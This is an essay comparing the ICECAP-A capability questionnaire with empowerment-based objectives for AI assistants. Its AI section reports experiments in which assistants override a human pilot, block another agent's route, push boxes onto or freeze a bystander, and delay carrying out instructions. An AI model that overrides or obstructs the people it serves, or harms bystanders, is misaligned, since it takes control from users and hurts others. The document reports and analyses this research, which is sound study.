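Flynn and colleagues put the weights of attachment and stability at about 22 per cent each and the other three attributes at about 18. These shares reflect the values at level 4. If weight is instead measured by how much the score falls from the top level to the bottom, attachment accounts for 25 per cent of the scale and achievement for 16.

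The tariff is additive, so a gain in friendship adds the same amount to the score whether or not the person is independent enough to go out and meet friends. Cookson had argued that the value of being able to walk depends on having places to go. An additive tariff cannot reflect this, and Flynn and colleagues acknowledge that their method could not estimate interactions between attributes.

Researchers in the Netherlands repeated the exercise with 1,002 people. *The ICEpop Capability Measure for Adults Instrument for Capabilities* (2022) reports that the Dutch respondents placed stability, attachment and enjoyment above autonomy and achievement. Enjoyment ranked higher than in Britain, but, as in Britain, improvements from a low level were worth more than improvements from a high one. Researchers elsewhere often have to use another country's tariff. *Capability wellbeing of parents caring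 for children with rare diseases*, a 2025 survey of Chinese parents, used the British values because China had none of its own. The Chinese questionnaire also has "kindness" in place of "love" and "friendship", so the survey applied British values to wording that British respondents had not seen.

### ICECAP-O and other capability measures

ICECAP-O, the version for older people, came first. *Capability instruments in economic evaluations of health-related interventions* (Helter, Coast and colleagues, 2019) reports that it was developed from interviews with 40 people aged 65 and over. Its attributes are attachment, security, role, enjoyment and control. Security mainly concerns the future, whereas stability in ICECAP-A also covers how settled people feel now. Role means doing things that make one feel valued. Achievement, in ICECAP-A, is broader because it includes getting ahead.

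Helter and colleagues found 14 capability measures in 98 studies, including ICECAP-SCM for people near the end of life. Three others illustrate the range:

- ASCOT, the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit, covers eight aspects of daily life, such as food, cleanliness, safety and dignity, and its weights also come from best-worst scaling.
- OxCAP-MH, for users of mental health services, has 16 items, including how likely people think they are to face discrimination, and gives every item the same weight.
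- OCAP-18, for public health, has 18 items, such as being free to decide how to live, and no values from the public.

Researchers who weight items equally don't need a valuation study, but equal weighting is also a value judgement. It implies that a one-level change on any item matters as much as a one-level change on any other, which the British interviews contradict for the five attributes of ICECAP-A.

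### Consistency and sensitivity

A useful measure should give the same result when nothing has changed. Al-Janabi, Flynn and colleagues tested this in *Test–retest reliability of capability measurement in the UK general population* (2014). In their study, 237 members of an online panel completed ICECAP-A and the older, three-level EQ-5D twice, two weeks apart. They set aside 50 people who said that their health or quality of life had changed. Among the other 187, 84 per cent changed at least one answer on ICECAP-A, compared with 38 per cent on the EQ-5D.

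That comparison makes ICECAP-A look worse than it is, because it has four levels per question to the EQ-5D's three and far fewer people choose the top answer on every question. The researchers also calculated the intra-class correlation between people's total scores on the two occasions, which would be 1 if everyone's score stayed the same. It was 0.72 for ICECAP-A and 0.83 for the EQ-5D. The lower figure is acceptable for comparing the averages of large groups in a trial but is a weaker basis for a decision about one person. Al-Janabi and colleagues suggest that a person's sense of autonomy may be less stable than their mobility.

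Scores should also differ between people in different circumstances. Al-Janabi, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure*, wrote down 97 expected associations before analysing answers from 418 British adults. Of these, 67 were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. For example, people in paid work reported more capability for achievement, and people with recent financial worries reported less stability. Surprisingly, a recent bereavement had no detectable association with attachment, and living in a deprived area had none with any attribute.

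ICECAP-A scores also tend to be higher in healthier people. Helter and colleagues report that most correlations between capability and health measures lie between 0.41 and 0.64. Among 941 Dutch adults, the correlation between ICECAP-A and the five-level EQ-5D was 0.60, which means the two scores share roughly a third of their variation (0.60² = 0.36). Some overlap is expected because illness limits what people can do. If the overlap were nearly complete, there would be little reason to use both questionnaires.

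In a clinical trial, it matters most whether scores change when patients get better or worse. *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A* (Keeley, Al-Janabi and colleagues, 2015) followed older adults with knee pain through six months of a trial of exercise programmes. Their average capability score at the start was 0.89, which left little room to improve. Among 97 patients whose EQ-5D weight had clearly risen (by 0.29 on average), the ICECAP-A score rose by only 0.021. Among 38 whose EQ-5D weight had clearly fallen (by 0.31 on average), it fell by 0.054. The researchers selected these patients for large changes on the EQ-5D, some of which would have been chance, so the contrast between the two measures is partly artificial.

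The researchers also grouped patients by changes in anxiety. ICECAP-A scores fell by 0.071 where anxiety had worsened but rose by only 0.020 where it had eased. EQ-5D weights showed the opposite asymmetry, rising by 0.101 where anxiety had eased and barely changing where it had worsened. The ICECAP-A tariff explains some of the asymmetry in its scores, because it adds little for improvements near the top of the scale. But Keeley and colleagues found the same pattern when they added up the unweighted answers, so the tariff cannot be the whole cause. Patients who start with lower capability would provide a fairer test.

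### What people can do and what they do

Any reasonable measure of well-being might pass these tests, including one that recorded only functionings. ICECAP-A is supposed to measure what people are able to do, and whether it does depends on how respondents understand "able" and "can".

In *Can capabilities be self-reported?*, Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues (2013) asked 34 people to think aloud as they completed ICECAP-A and the EQ-5D. Four raters then checked the transcripts for places where someone misunderstood a question or struggled to answer it. They agreed on 6 errors and 10 struggles in 170 ICECAP-A answers, and 12 errors and 3 struggles in 204 EQ-5D answers.

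Some of the 34 people distinguished capability from functioning. One woman said that she could have a lot of love and friendship but was "a bit picky and choosy" about company. A man who could cook, wash and iron, but would hate to have to, reported full independence. Others did not make the distinction. One man did not understand why the question about love used the word "can". He wondered if it meant that he was worthy of love, and answered with how much he had. Some people also thought of their aspirations, which gives a higher answer than thinking about the present, since more becomes possible over a longer period. Al-Janabi and colleagues conclude that people can report their capabilities but need clearer guidance on the period and constraints to consider.

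The most direct evidence comes from *Do capability and functioning differ?* (Al-Janabi, 2017), which used a revised ICECAP-A that asked people both what they were able to do and what they actually did. The 943 respondents were relatives of people who had had meningitis. Capability and functioning were equal in 86 per cent of the 4,637 pairs of answers. Capability was higher in 12 per cent, and functioning was higher in the remaining 2 per cent, which is logically impossible. About a third of respondents reported more capability than functioning on at least one attribute. This gap was most common for achievement (17 per cent of respondents) and least common for attachment (8 per cent).

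These figures could mean that most people take up the love, security and pleasure open to them, so that capability and functioning are the same most of the time. They could also mean that many people cannot tell the questions apart and answer both by describing their present lives. Al-Janabi could not separate these explanations. He also points out that placing the questions together may have drawn attention to differences people would otherwise have overlooked. In the ordinary questionnaire, which never mentions functioning, even fewer people may think about options they are not using.

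On autonomy, 14.7 per cent of people with a health problem reported more capability than functioning, compared with 5.4 per cent of those in full health. This also suggests that the gap does not always reflect free choice, since few of those with a health problem can have chosen to depend on others. They may instead have reported what they could do if they were well. Nussbaum distinguishes "internal capability", which depends on the person alone, from "combined capability", which also requires the right circumstances. Sen's real freedom to achieve a functioning is closer to combined capability. If ill people have internal capability in mind when they answer, their scores overstate their freedom.

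People with degrees reported much the same functionings as those without, but higher capabilities. Al-Janabi suggests that a government that wants to expand capability may prefer to spend on education, while one that wants to improve functioning may prefer to spend on health care. He adds that graduates may be better at telling the two questions apart, in which case the finding is weak evidence of greater freedom.

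In their survey of 418 adults, Al-Janabi and colleagues approached the matter differently, by asking how far people agreed with three statements about freedom. The table gives the strength of the association between the replies and each of three measures:

| Statement | ICECAP-A | EQ-5D | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life is full of opportunities | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| What happens to me is out of my control (reversed) | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
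| I can do the things in life I want to do | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

ICECAP-A has the highest figure in every row, but only its lead over happiness on the third statement was statistically significant. The other differences could be due to chance. The statements are also self-reports, so an optimistic person would score well on all of them. The evidence is consistent with ICECAP-A capturing some freedom that the other measures miss, but does not show that the amount is large.

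### Five separate maxima

Karimi, Brazier and Basarir argue in *The Capability Approach* that the answers would misdescribe a capability set even if everyone understood "can" as intended. Each question concerns the most a person could have of one attribute on its own. But a capability set contains combinations of attribute levels, and the best level of one attribute may be incompatible with the best level of another.

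A woman might have to choose between taking a job abroad and staying near her family. Abroad she could achieve in all aspects of her life but have only a little love, friendship and support, which gives a profile of 42444. At home she could have a lot of love but achieve in only a few aspects of her life, which gives 44424. Her other attributes are at level 4 in both places. On the UK tariff, the life abroad scores 0.87 and the life at home 0.91. But if she answers each question separately, she can truthfully choose the top answer to all five and score 1.00, although neither life open to her is that good. That is also the score of someone who could enjoy both the career and the family.

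Karimi and colleagues add that the score is the wrong kind of measure even without such conflicts, because it values one point in the set and ignores the rest. Jill, who becomes an engineer whether or not she could have taught or nursed, could report full capability for achievement in both societies. In effect, ICECAP-A comes close to valuing a set by its best option, and it exceeds even that value when the attributes conflict. It does not count options, so the objection about twenty brands of painkiller does not apply. For the same reason, losing an unused option lowers the score only if the person feels less able to achieve one of the five attributes.

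The think-aloud interviews suggest that not everyone reports separate maxima. One respondent remarked, "I am married so you're never completely independent." Karimi and colleagues quote this as evidence that relationships and independence conflict. But it also shows the respondent taking that conflict into account by describing the independence possible within the life already chosen. Answering this way avoids reporting an impossible combination, but it moves the answer towards functioning. The question wording does not specify whether respondents should do this.

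Differences in how patients interpret "can" matter less in a trial than in a theory of freedom. If patients in both arms understand the word in the same mixture of ways, the difference between their average scores still shows which treatment improved the five attributes more. It is less clear how much of that improvement was an increase in freedom. Karimi and colleagues accept that functioning may often be an adequate guide to capability, and they know of no method that could value whole capability sets instead.

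### Adaptation

Self-reported capability, like reported satisfaction, may mislead when people have adjusted to a narrow life. A man who has not left home for ten years may no longer think of travel, evening classes or new friends as things he lacks, and may report that he can achieve in many aspects of his life.

The capability approach partly addresses this problem by asking people what they can have, not how content they are. Someone can be content with few friends and still recognise that she could not have more. The top answer on attachment in ICECAP-O is having all the love and friendship "that I want", which a person can reach by wanting less. ICECAP-A uses "a lot" instead, which rules this out, although people still decide for themselves how much counts as a lot.

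Al-Janabi and colleagues observed two kinds of adaptation in the think-aloud interviews. When answering ICECAP-A, older people changed what they meant by achievement, from careers to health, hobbies and family. When answering the EQ-5D, people changed the standard by which they judged themselves. For example, a 77-year-old man who had to sit down every half hour reported no problems with mobility because he felt he was doing well for his age. The researchers consider the second kind more worrying because it systematically hides problems, and they did not find it in the ICECAP-A answers.

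Their defence of the first kind is reasonable for people who have had a career and moved on, but weaker for those who never had the chance. An unemployed man of 55 who decides that achievement now means tending his garden may have changed his goals freely or given up on work after many rejections, and his answer would be the same either way. The sample was also small and included few people in poor health, and nobody was interviewed before and after a setback. So the study gives some reassurance about ordinary ageing but little about severe deprivation, which was Sen's main concern.

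A further safeguard is that the values come from the general population. A person who has grown used to loneliness may describe it too favourably, but does not alone determine how much weight it gets. Adaptation may still have influenced the values. In the valuation study, Flynn and colleagues found that lonelier respondents placed less importance on attachment and more on stability and autonomy. They may have stopped valuing what they could not have, or people who care little for company may end up with less of it. The interviews took place at a single point in time, so they cannot show which explanation is right. Few respondents reported having little or no love, friendship and support, so any effect on the tariff is probably slight. The researchers recommend that future studies include more people with poor capability.

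More concrete questions might help with both adaptation and the trouble over "can". Al-Janabi and colleagues expect people to find it easier to say whether they are able to walk to the shops than whether they are able to be independent. But a questionnaire of such questions would have to be much longer to cover a whole life, and best-worst scaling works only with a few attributes.

### Use in trials and at NICE

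Researchers now include ICECAP-A in a variety of trials, usually beside a health measure. *Assessing a facilitated social network intervention for health outcomes*, a 2026 report on a trial with lonely and isolated people, uses QALYs in its main economic analysis and capability as a secondary outcome. The trial team calculated both years of full capability and years of sufficient capability, which exclude capability gains above a threshold. A Dutch protocol from the same year, *Adaptive mentalization-based integrative therapy for severe personality disorder and mental illness*, likewise pairs ICECAP-A with the EQ-5D and bases its planned cost-effectiveness ratio on QALYs.

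Studies more often put capability first where no illness is involved. *#KindnessbyPost* (2026) concerns a scheme intended to improve well-being and reduce loneliness in a generally healthy population. Its evaluators chose ICECAP-A because the scheme was not aimed at a health problem. They were testing whether they could collect the scores, and their study was too small to detect a change. In care homes, staff sometimes answer for residents, as they did on the standard ICECAP-O form for *Construct validity of measures of care home resident quality of life*, a 2025 study in England. This lets studies include people with advanced dementia, but a carer then has to judge what someone else would be able to do.

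Official bodies accept capability measures for limited uses. Helter and colleagues reported in 2019 that the Dutch health care institute recommended ICECAP-O alongside the EQ-5D for long-term care. In England, NICE's manual for developing guidelines has listed ASCOT and ICECAP since 2014 as possible measures of effects other than health. NICE allows these effects to count when an intervention focuses on social care, or when the public sector pays for it and it has outcomes beyond health.

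Zhang, Saygın Avşar and colleagues (2026), in *Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit and ICEpop Capability Measure in Decision Making*, checked NICE's social care and public health guidelines up to August 2025 to see how ASCOT and ICECAP had been used. Committees saw evidence based on ASCOT for 4 of 110 guidelines and on ICECAP for 1 of 96. Neither measure had much influence on their decisions, either because the trials had weaknesses or because the committees relied on other evidence.

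Zhang and colleagues interviewed five experts about the reasons. Social care research has far less funding than medical research, so few trials could have used the measures, and one expert therefore thought that a different questionnaire would have made no difference. Others pointed to the lack of an accepted price for a year of full capability. NICE has a standard range for judging the cost per QALY, but no equivalent for capability. Researchers have proposed a figure for ICECAP-A, but it would not apply to ICECAP-O, which has a different tariff. Two of the experts doubted that the lack of a price was a serious obstacle, since NICE's range for the QALY had grown out of practice before anyone stated it.

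One of the five objected to the whole project, arguing that the country funds health care to improve health and that any gain in well-being is secondary. Zhang and colleagues reply that this does not hold for social care in England. The Care Act 2014 requires local authorities to promote people's well-being, including their dignity and their control over daily life, and many of the people they support have conditions that no treatment will improve.

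## Empowerment as an AI objective: what the formulas reward

The researchers who developed ICECAP-A began by asking people what mattered in their lives. AI researchers working on empowerment have mostly tried to avoid this step. They want a measure of empowerment that a machine can calculate from its own model of the world, using only the actions open to a person and the likely results of each.

### Actions as a message

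The first such number came from research on artificial creatures. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a single aim, "keep your options open", that could guide any animal or robot, whatever its task. They had noticed that very different creatures seek out situations in which they could do many things. For example, high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more activities to choose from.

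To measure this they borrowed from information theory, the mathematics of communication. They treated an agent's actions as a message and the later state of its surroundings as what the receiver gets. Channel-capacity empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the actions can carry into that state:

E = max I(A; S), taking the maximum over all ways of choosing between the actions

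I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) ÷ p(s)], summing over all actions a and later states s

Here p(a) is how often the agent takes action a, p(s|a) is the chance that action a leads to state s, and p(s) is the overall chance of s. An action may also be a sequence of steps.

Suppose that each of k actions leads with certainty to a different outcome. Taking all the actions equally often gives the maximum, so p(s) = 1/k, p(s|a) = 1 and E = log₂ k. E is 1 bit for two outcomes and 3 bits for eight. If a hundred actions all have the same result, E is log₂ 1 = 0.

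Now suppose a drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee, and delivers the wrong drink one time in ten. The maximum again comes from pressing each button half the time:

E = 0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.53 bits

An occasional slip removes almost half the empowerment. The loss is large because the formula measures how much someone would learn about which button the customer pressed from seeing only the cup.

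Klyubin and colleagues tried the measure on an agent that moves around an endless grid, one square at a time. In five steps it can reach 61 squares, which gives log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits. A fixed box blocks some routes and lowers the figure slightly for an agent standing near it. A box that the agent can push raises the figure to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent then controls where the box ends up as well. Nothing in the program specified that boxes matter, but the extra 1.86 bits are the same whether or not moving the box serves any purpose. When outcomes are certain, channel-capacity empowerment ranks situations by the number of options, as Pattanaik and Xu's theorem does, so no outcome gets extra value for being good.

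### Empowering somebody else

With a small change, the formula can serve as an assistant's objective. The actions are now the human's, and the assistant acts to increase the information they carry. This is appealing because the assistant does not have to work out what the human wants. Other methods try to infer this from behaviour and may get it wrong.

Empowerment is impractical to compute exactly in all but small worlds, so researchers approximate it. Du and colleagues (2020) used the spread of the states a person would reach by acting at random, as Heitzig and Potham (2025) explain in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. Du's team tested this in a video game in which a human pilot lands a spacecraft with the help of an AI copilot. The copilot helped pilots land when empowerment had a moderate weight. When the weight was too high, it overrode the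 pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air can still reach more places than one on the ground.

Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to maximise the number of states that another agent could reach. It learned to open a door for the other agent and, if it planned far enough ahead, to keep out of the way. With a shorter planning horizon, it blocked the entrance to a tunnel that led to the reward, because an agent inside a tunnel can reach few states.

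In *Learning to Assist Humans Without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) adapted the formula for larger worlds by replacing its maximum with the way the person actually behaves. The resulting quantity, effective empowerment, is easier to calculate, and they trained a neural network to estimate it. Channel capacity concerns what a person could do, whereas effective empowerment depends partly on what the person does, so in Sen's terms the measure moves from capability towards functioning.

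### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

Most of this work used simple games, but *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that help people write code. These assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix.

The researchers cut finished programs off at random points and used a language model to estimate how predictable the rest of each program was. They found the longest continuation whose overall probability stayed above a threshold, and trained the assistant to write that much and stop. The assistant therefore learns to write the obvious code and leave the next decision to the user.

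Their justification is that the unpredictability of a keystroke limits how much information it can carry about the future, so somebody who types predictable text has little empowerment while typing it. But this is only an upper limit. A programmer's choice of variable name is hard to predict and may make no difference to anything, yet the method treats it like a decision about how the program should work.

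Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistant on 554 competition problems, with another language model acting as the programmer. Their training raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192 per cent compared with ordinary training on the same programs. They then recruited 18 people, who each worked for 15 minutes with the new assistant and 15 minutes with an untrained model limited to short suggestions. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which. Fourteen of the 18 said they would rather use the new assistant, and chance alone would produce such a result about once in 65 studies. The new assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other model, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the other model's, and they later deleted less of what they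 had accepted from the new assistant.

The study shows that people like an assistant that interrupts less and leaves decisions to them, but it is weaker evidence for empowerment as a general aim. The researchers did not measure how much influence participants had over their programs, and an assistant trained to stop when unsure might have pleased them as much. The tasks were also competition puzzles, in which the programmer's goal is fixed and nobody else is affected.

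### The person who is not the user

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) examined how an assistant that helps one person affects others. They built five-by-five grid worlds containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. The user and the bystander each head for a goal, which reappears elsewhere once reached. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment, looking three steps ahead, and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

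They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability. The table shows the percentage in which the assistant disempowered the bystander:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43 | 49 |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

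Assistants of both kinds often harmed the bystander, though they had no incentive to. In one layout, an empowerment-maximising assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal. It could not pull them back, and it stayed on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have helped the user.

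Empowerment does better than goal inference in every row, and clearly better in the last two. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant in the last row froze the bystander to remove a source of interference. The empowerment estimate already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so the empowerment assistant had less to gain from freezing anyone. Neither assistant gave any weight to the bystander's freedom, so if this explanation is right, the bystander benefited from a modelling assumption.

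One remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's in the assistant's objective. The researchers tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The researchers also note that nobody knows how to weight the two people, and that the assistant would have to know what actions are open to every bystander.

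### From one goal to everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham include everyone from the start. Their AI has a model of the world, a set of possible goals for each person, and a model of how a person with a given goal would behave. A goal is a set of states of the world in which the person would have what they wanted. The calculation has four steps.

The first concerns one person and one goal, g. The person's capability C(g) is 1 if the goal is already attained. Otherwise

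C(g) = γ × (average value of C(g) in the next state)

where γ is a little below 1. C(g) is the chance of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. With γ = 0.99, a goal that the person is certain to reach in ten steps scores 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90, and one with an even chance of success at that point scores 0.45. The chance is the one the person really has, given their habits and mistakes and what other people are likely to do.

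The second step adds up all the person's possible goals to give goal-attainment power, in bits:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The reliability parameter ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so one goal that the person can attain for certain outweighs two goals that each have a 50% chance of being attained.

The third step combines everyone alive at a given moment, and the fourth combines all future moments:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summing over people

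L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−ηP))^ρ], summing over times t

E is the average over possible futures. The parameter ξ makes a gain count for more when it goes to someone with little power, and η makes gains count for more at times when people have little power. γᵣ discounts the future and ρ penalises uncertainty. The AI usually takes actions that lead to a high L, but not always the one that leads to the highest. Heitzig and Potham built in this restraint because their formulas will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, and an AI that maximised L without limit might sacrifice them.

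### What the axioms settle

Like Pattanaik and Xu, Heitzig and Potham derive their formula from axioms. Three of the axioms for individual power are technical. Power rises smoothly whenever any C(g) rises, goals on which two situations do not differ do not affect how those situations compare, and adding an unattainable goal changes nothing. The other four contain most of the substance:

- Neutrality: only the values of C(g) matter, not which goals they belong to.
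- Reliability preference: moving some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- Delay invariance: if a delay reduces every C(g) in the same proportion, the ranking of situations stays the same.
- Composition additivity: when two parts of life do not affect each other, their bits add up. Someone who can choose any of four meals and any of eight films has 2 + 3 = 5 bits, because there are 32 combinations.

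Neutrality and the technical axioms require power to depend on a sum over goals, with the same function applied to every C(g). Reliability preference makes this function curve upwards, and delay invariance then restricts it to the form C(g)^ζ, with ζ above 1. Composition additivity requires taking the logarithm of the sum.

Other parts of the objective are Heitzig and Potham's own choices. Their axioms for C(g) leave its exact form open, and they acknowledge picking the simplest one. The axioms for combining moments in time permit three kinds of formula, and they choose the one that gives the AI a reason to even out power over time. They also have to set seven parameters, including the one that controls how strongly the AI maximises. Members of the public had no say in these parameters, though they did supply the values behind the UK tariff for ICECAP-A.

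They give an argument for setting ζ at 2. Suppose there are k possible outcomes and each is a goal. A person who can bring about any of them for certain has log₂ k bits. If chance alone picks the outcome, every C(g) is 1/k and the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k. They see this as the opposite extreme, in which nature has all the power, so they want it to score −log₂ k, which requires ζ = 2. The argument rests on symmetry, not on anything people have said about how much they dislike unreliable options.

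### The drinks machine again

With ζ = 2, and leaving out the discount for delay, the faulty drinks machine gives

I = log₂(0.9² + 0.9²) = log₂ 1.62 = 0.70 bits

compared with 0.53 bits of channel capacity. Variations on the machine separate the two measures further:

| Machine | Channel-capacity empowerment (bits) | Goal-attainment power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Each button gives the right drink | 1 | 1 |
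| Each button gives the wrong drink one time in ten | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Both buttons give tea | 0 | 0 |
| Both buttons give a random drink | 0 | −1 |
| Each button gives the right drink, but the labels have worn off | 1 | −1 |

The table has negative figures because it counts only the two drinks as goals, a simplification that Heitzig and Potham also use when comparing the measures. In their full version, a person's current state always satisfies at least one possible goal, which adds at least 1 to the sum and keeps individual power from falling below zero.

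The last row shows the main advantage of their measure. A customer who cannot tell the buttons apart gets the drink she wants half the time, but channel capacity is still a full bit because her actions determine the outcome, even though she does not know how. A reader of Cannell's essay, discussed below, gave an extreme example in which a box encrypts a person's every movement and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Her channel capacity would be enormous, but her goal-attainment power would be low because she would have no idea how to bring about anything she wanted.

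The scores in the third row are harder to justify. A machine that only gives tea scores the same as one that only gives coffee, and both score higher than a machine that gives a random drink. That ranking makes sense for someone who wants to plan ahead, but a customer who hates tea would prefer the random machine to the tea machine.

### How many options to offer

An AI that maximised channel capacity would offer people as many options as it could. Heitzig and Potham show that theirs would stop at some point, because people make more mistakes with longer menus. Suppose a person wants one of k options, and her chance of picking it is

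p = e^β ÷ (e^β + k − 1)

where β measures how rational she is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β rises she makes fewer mistakes. Each option is a possible goal with C(g) = p, so her power is

I = log₂(k × p^ζ) = log₂ k + ζ log₂ e^β − ζ log₂(e^β + k − 1)

A further option adds to the first term and takes away from the last. The two effects balance when 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), which gives

k = (e^β − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1)

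For β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is (20.1 − 1) ÷ 1, or about 19 options. With five options, she picks the right one 83 per cent of the time and has 1.80 bits of power. With 19 she has 2.40 bits, and with 100 she has only 1.51.

With 19 options, this person picks the one she wants only 53 per cent of the time. A patient choosing between 19 treatments at that rate would probably feel overwhelmed, though Heitzig and Potham say that their AI will avoid overwhelming people with options. With ζ = 2, a more rational person would still succeed only just over half the time, because the formula would give her a longer menu. Raising ζ to 3 shortens the menu to nine or ten options and raises the success rate to about 70 per cent, so ζ, which they set by an argument from symmetry, has a large practical effect.

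The model also treats all mistakes alike, so picking another brand of the right painkiller counts as a failure just like picking the wrong drug. This still improves on plain counting, which would rank the hundred-option menu first.

The possibility of mistakes also leads the AI to check instructions. If a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and γ is 0.99, asking once for confirmation raises the discounted chance that she gets what she intended from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, because of the delay and the risk that she fails to confirm a correct order. The AI does eventually obey, because something it never let her do would not count as one of her options.

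### Closer to Sen, and further from him

Like capability in Sen's sense, goal-attainment power depends on a person's circumstances as well as their resources. Two wheelchair users with the same health and income would have different scores if only one had a lift, provided the AI's model of the world included the lift. The measure also accounts for limited rationality, so Bossert's confused patient gains little power from the key to the medicine cupboard because he would probably take the wrong medicine.

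Heitzig and Potham's measure can also deal with the fault that Karimi and colleagues found in ICECAP-A, which can give a woman full marks for both a career abroad and a life near her family even if she has to choose between them. The empowerment measure treats having both at once as a separate goal, which adds nothing to her score if she cannot attain it.

The departure from Sen is neutrality, which counts every possible goal alike, whether or not anyone has reason to value it. If outcomes are certain, three dreadful options give log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, the same as three wonderful ones, and a fourth dreadful option raises the figure to 2 bits. Sen's objection to counting options therefore applies here too. Neutrality plays the same role as simple anonymity did in Pattanaik and Xu's theorem.

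Heitzig and Potham defend neutrality between goals on practical grounds. An AI that weighted goals by their worth would need a deep understanding of human values, and mistakes in that understanding could be dangerous. Their caution is reasonable, but even without weights, somebody has to judge what counts as one goal. They acknowledge that dividing some goals into many more variants than others can distort the score, and that somebody could do this deliberately. For example, if the set of goals lists "drink tea" once and "drink coffee" in fifty varieties, an AI will protect the coffee supply first. They suggest treating each state of the world as one goal to avoid this, but then the result depends on how finely the model divides the world into states.

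They also suggest a compromise in which the AI gradually learns which goals a person is likely to have and gives those more weight. This would bring the measure closer to Arrow's averaging over possible preferences. The weights would still reflect how likely the person is to have a goal rather than how good it would be to attain it. Their paper is theoretical, and they leave practical tests to later work.

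### Is empowerment almost all an AI needs?

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) makes a case for leaving human values out of an AI's objective. It starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek much the same means. Being healthy, rich and well informed helps people whether they want to raise a family, write symphonies or explore space, and the further ahead people plan, the more their plans have in common. Cannell concludes that an AI that gives people these means will serve their long-term goals without having to know what they are.

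He adds that the values least connected with empowerment are the most likely to change over the centuries, so an AI built to pursue today's version of them could do lasting harm. He expects any highly capable AI to need a way of estimating its own future power, and thinks a selfish AI and an altruistic one may differ mainly in whose power they maximise.

Several readers of the essay accepted much of its premise but rejected its conclusion. One doubted that an AI would acquire a reliable concept of empowerment just by learning about the world, since he himself could not say how to spend a trillion dollars on empowering a pet turtle. A precise formula would help with that problem. He also argued that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves, so an AI that cares only about empowerment would want different things for them than they want. That objection is harder to answer.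 Charlie Steiner, another reader, argued that such an AI would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them. It might even try to change them into people who want only power.

In reply, Cannell agrees that a long-term view favours saving over spending. He suggests adjusting the AI's discount rate to match human impatience, or having the AI learn people's short-term values and use empowerment only for the long term. He thinks brainwashing is unlikely because a very capable AI could create wealth for people more effectively than it could turn them into better earners. He argues that the game in which the copilot hovered was too short to be a fair test. If the craft could run out of fuel and the pilot had years of work to do on the ground, landing safely would keep more options open.

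These replies narrow the claim considerably. If the AI must learn what people enjoy in the short term, it needs the kind of knowledge about values that empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. The answer about the spacecraft works only because landing leads to further options, and many things people do with their freedom don't. One reader mentioned tourists who shut themselves in a submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. They give up options on purpose, so an assistant that kept those options open would get in their way. This objection applies less to Heitzig and Potham's AI, which would obey in the end but would still have an incentive to delay.

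One respondent in the ICECAP interviews remarked that nobody who is married is ever completely independent. Suppose marriage raises someone from a little love, friendship and support to a lot, and lowers their independence from the top level to the next one down. On the UK tariff, they gain 0.131 for attachment and lose 0.032 for autonomy, so their score rises by 0.099. Under either empowerment measure, the result depends on whether marriage opens up more possible futures than it closes, regardless of how much the person values love or independence.

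## Length of life: what each measure says about death and added years

Scores in ICECAP points or in bits describe a life at one moment. But a health service also has to compare treatments that improve life with treatments that prolong it, and an AI system that assists people for years may affect how long they live. Both cases require a measure that places death on its scale, and how much death counts depends on which state has the value zero.

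### Where the zero goes

When analysts multiply years by a score, an added year is worth the whole score, while an improvement is worth only the difference between two scores. Moving the scale's zero point therefore changes the value of added years but not of improvements. Suppose every score went up by 0.1. A treatment that used to raise patients from 0.5 to 0.75 would now raise them from 0.6 to 0.85, which is still a gain of 0.25 a year. But a treatment that keeps patients alive at the lower level would be worth 0.6 a year instead of 0.5.

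The QALY scale assigns zero to being dead, and the time trade-off bases this on people's choices. A patient who dies but would otherwise have lived ten more years at a weight of 0.6 loses six QALYs.

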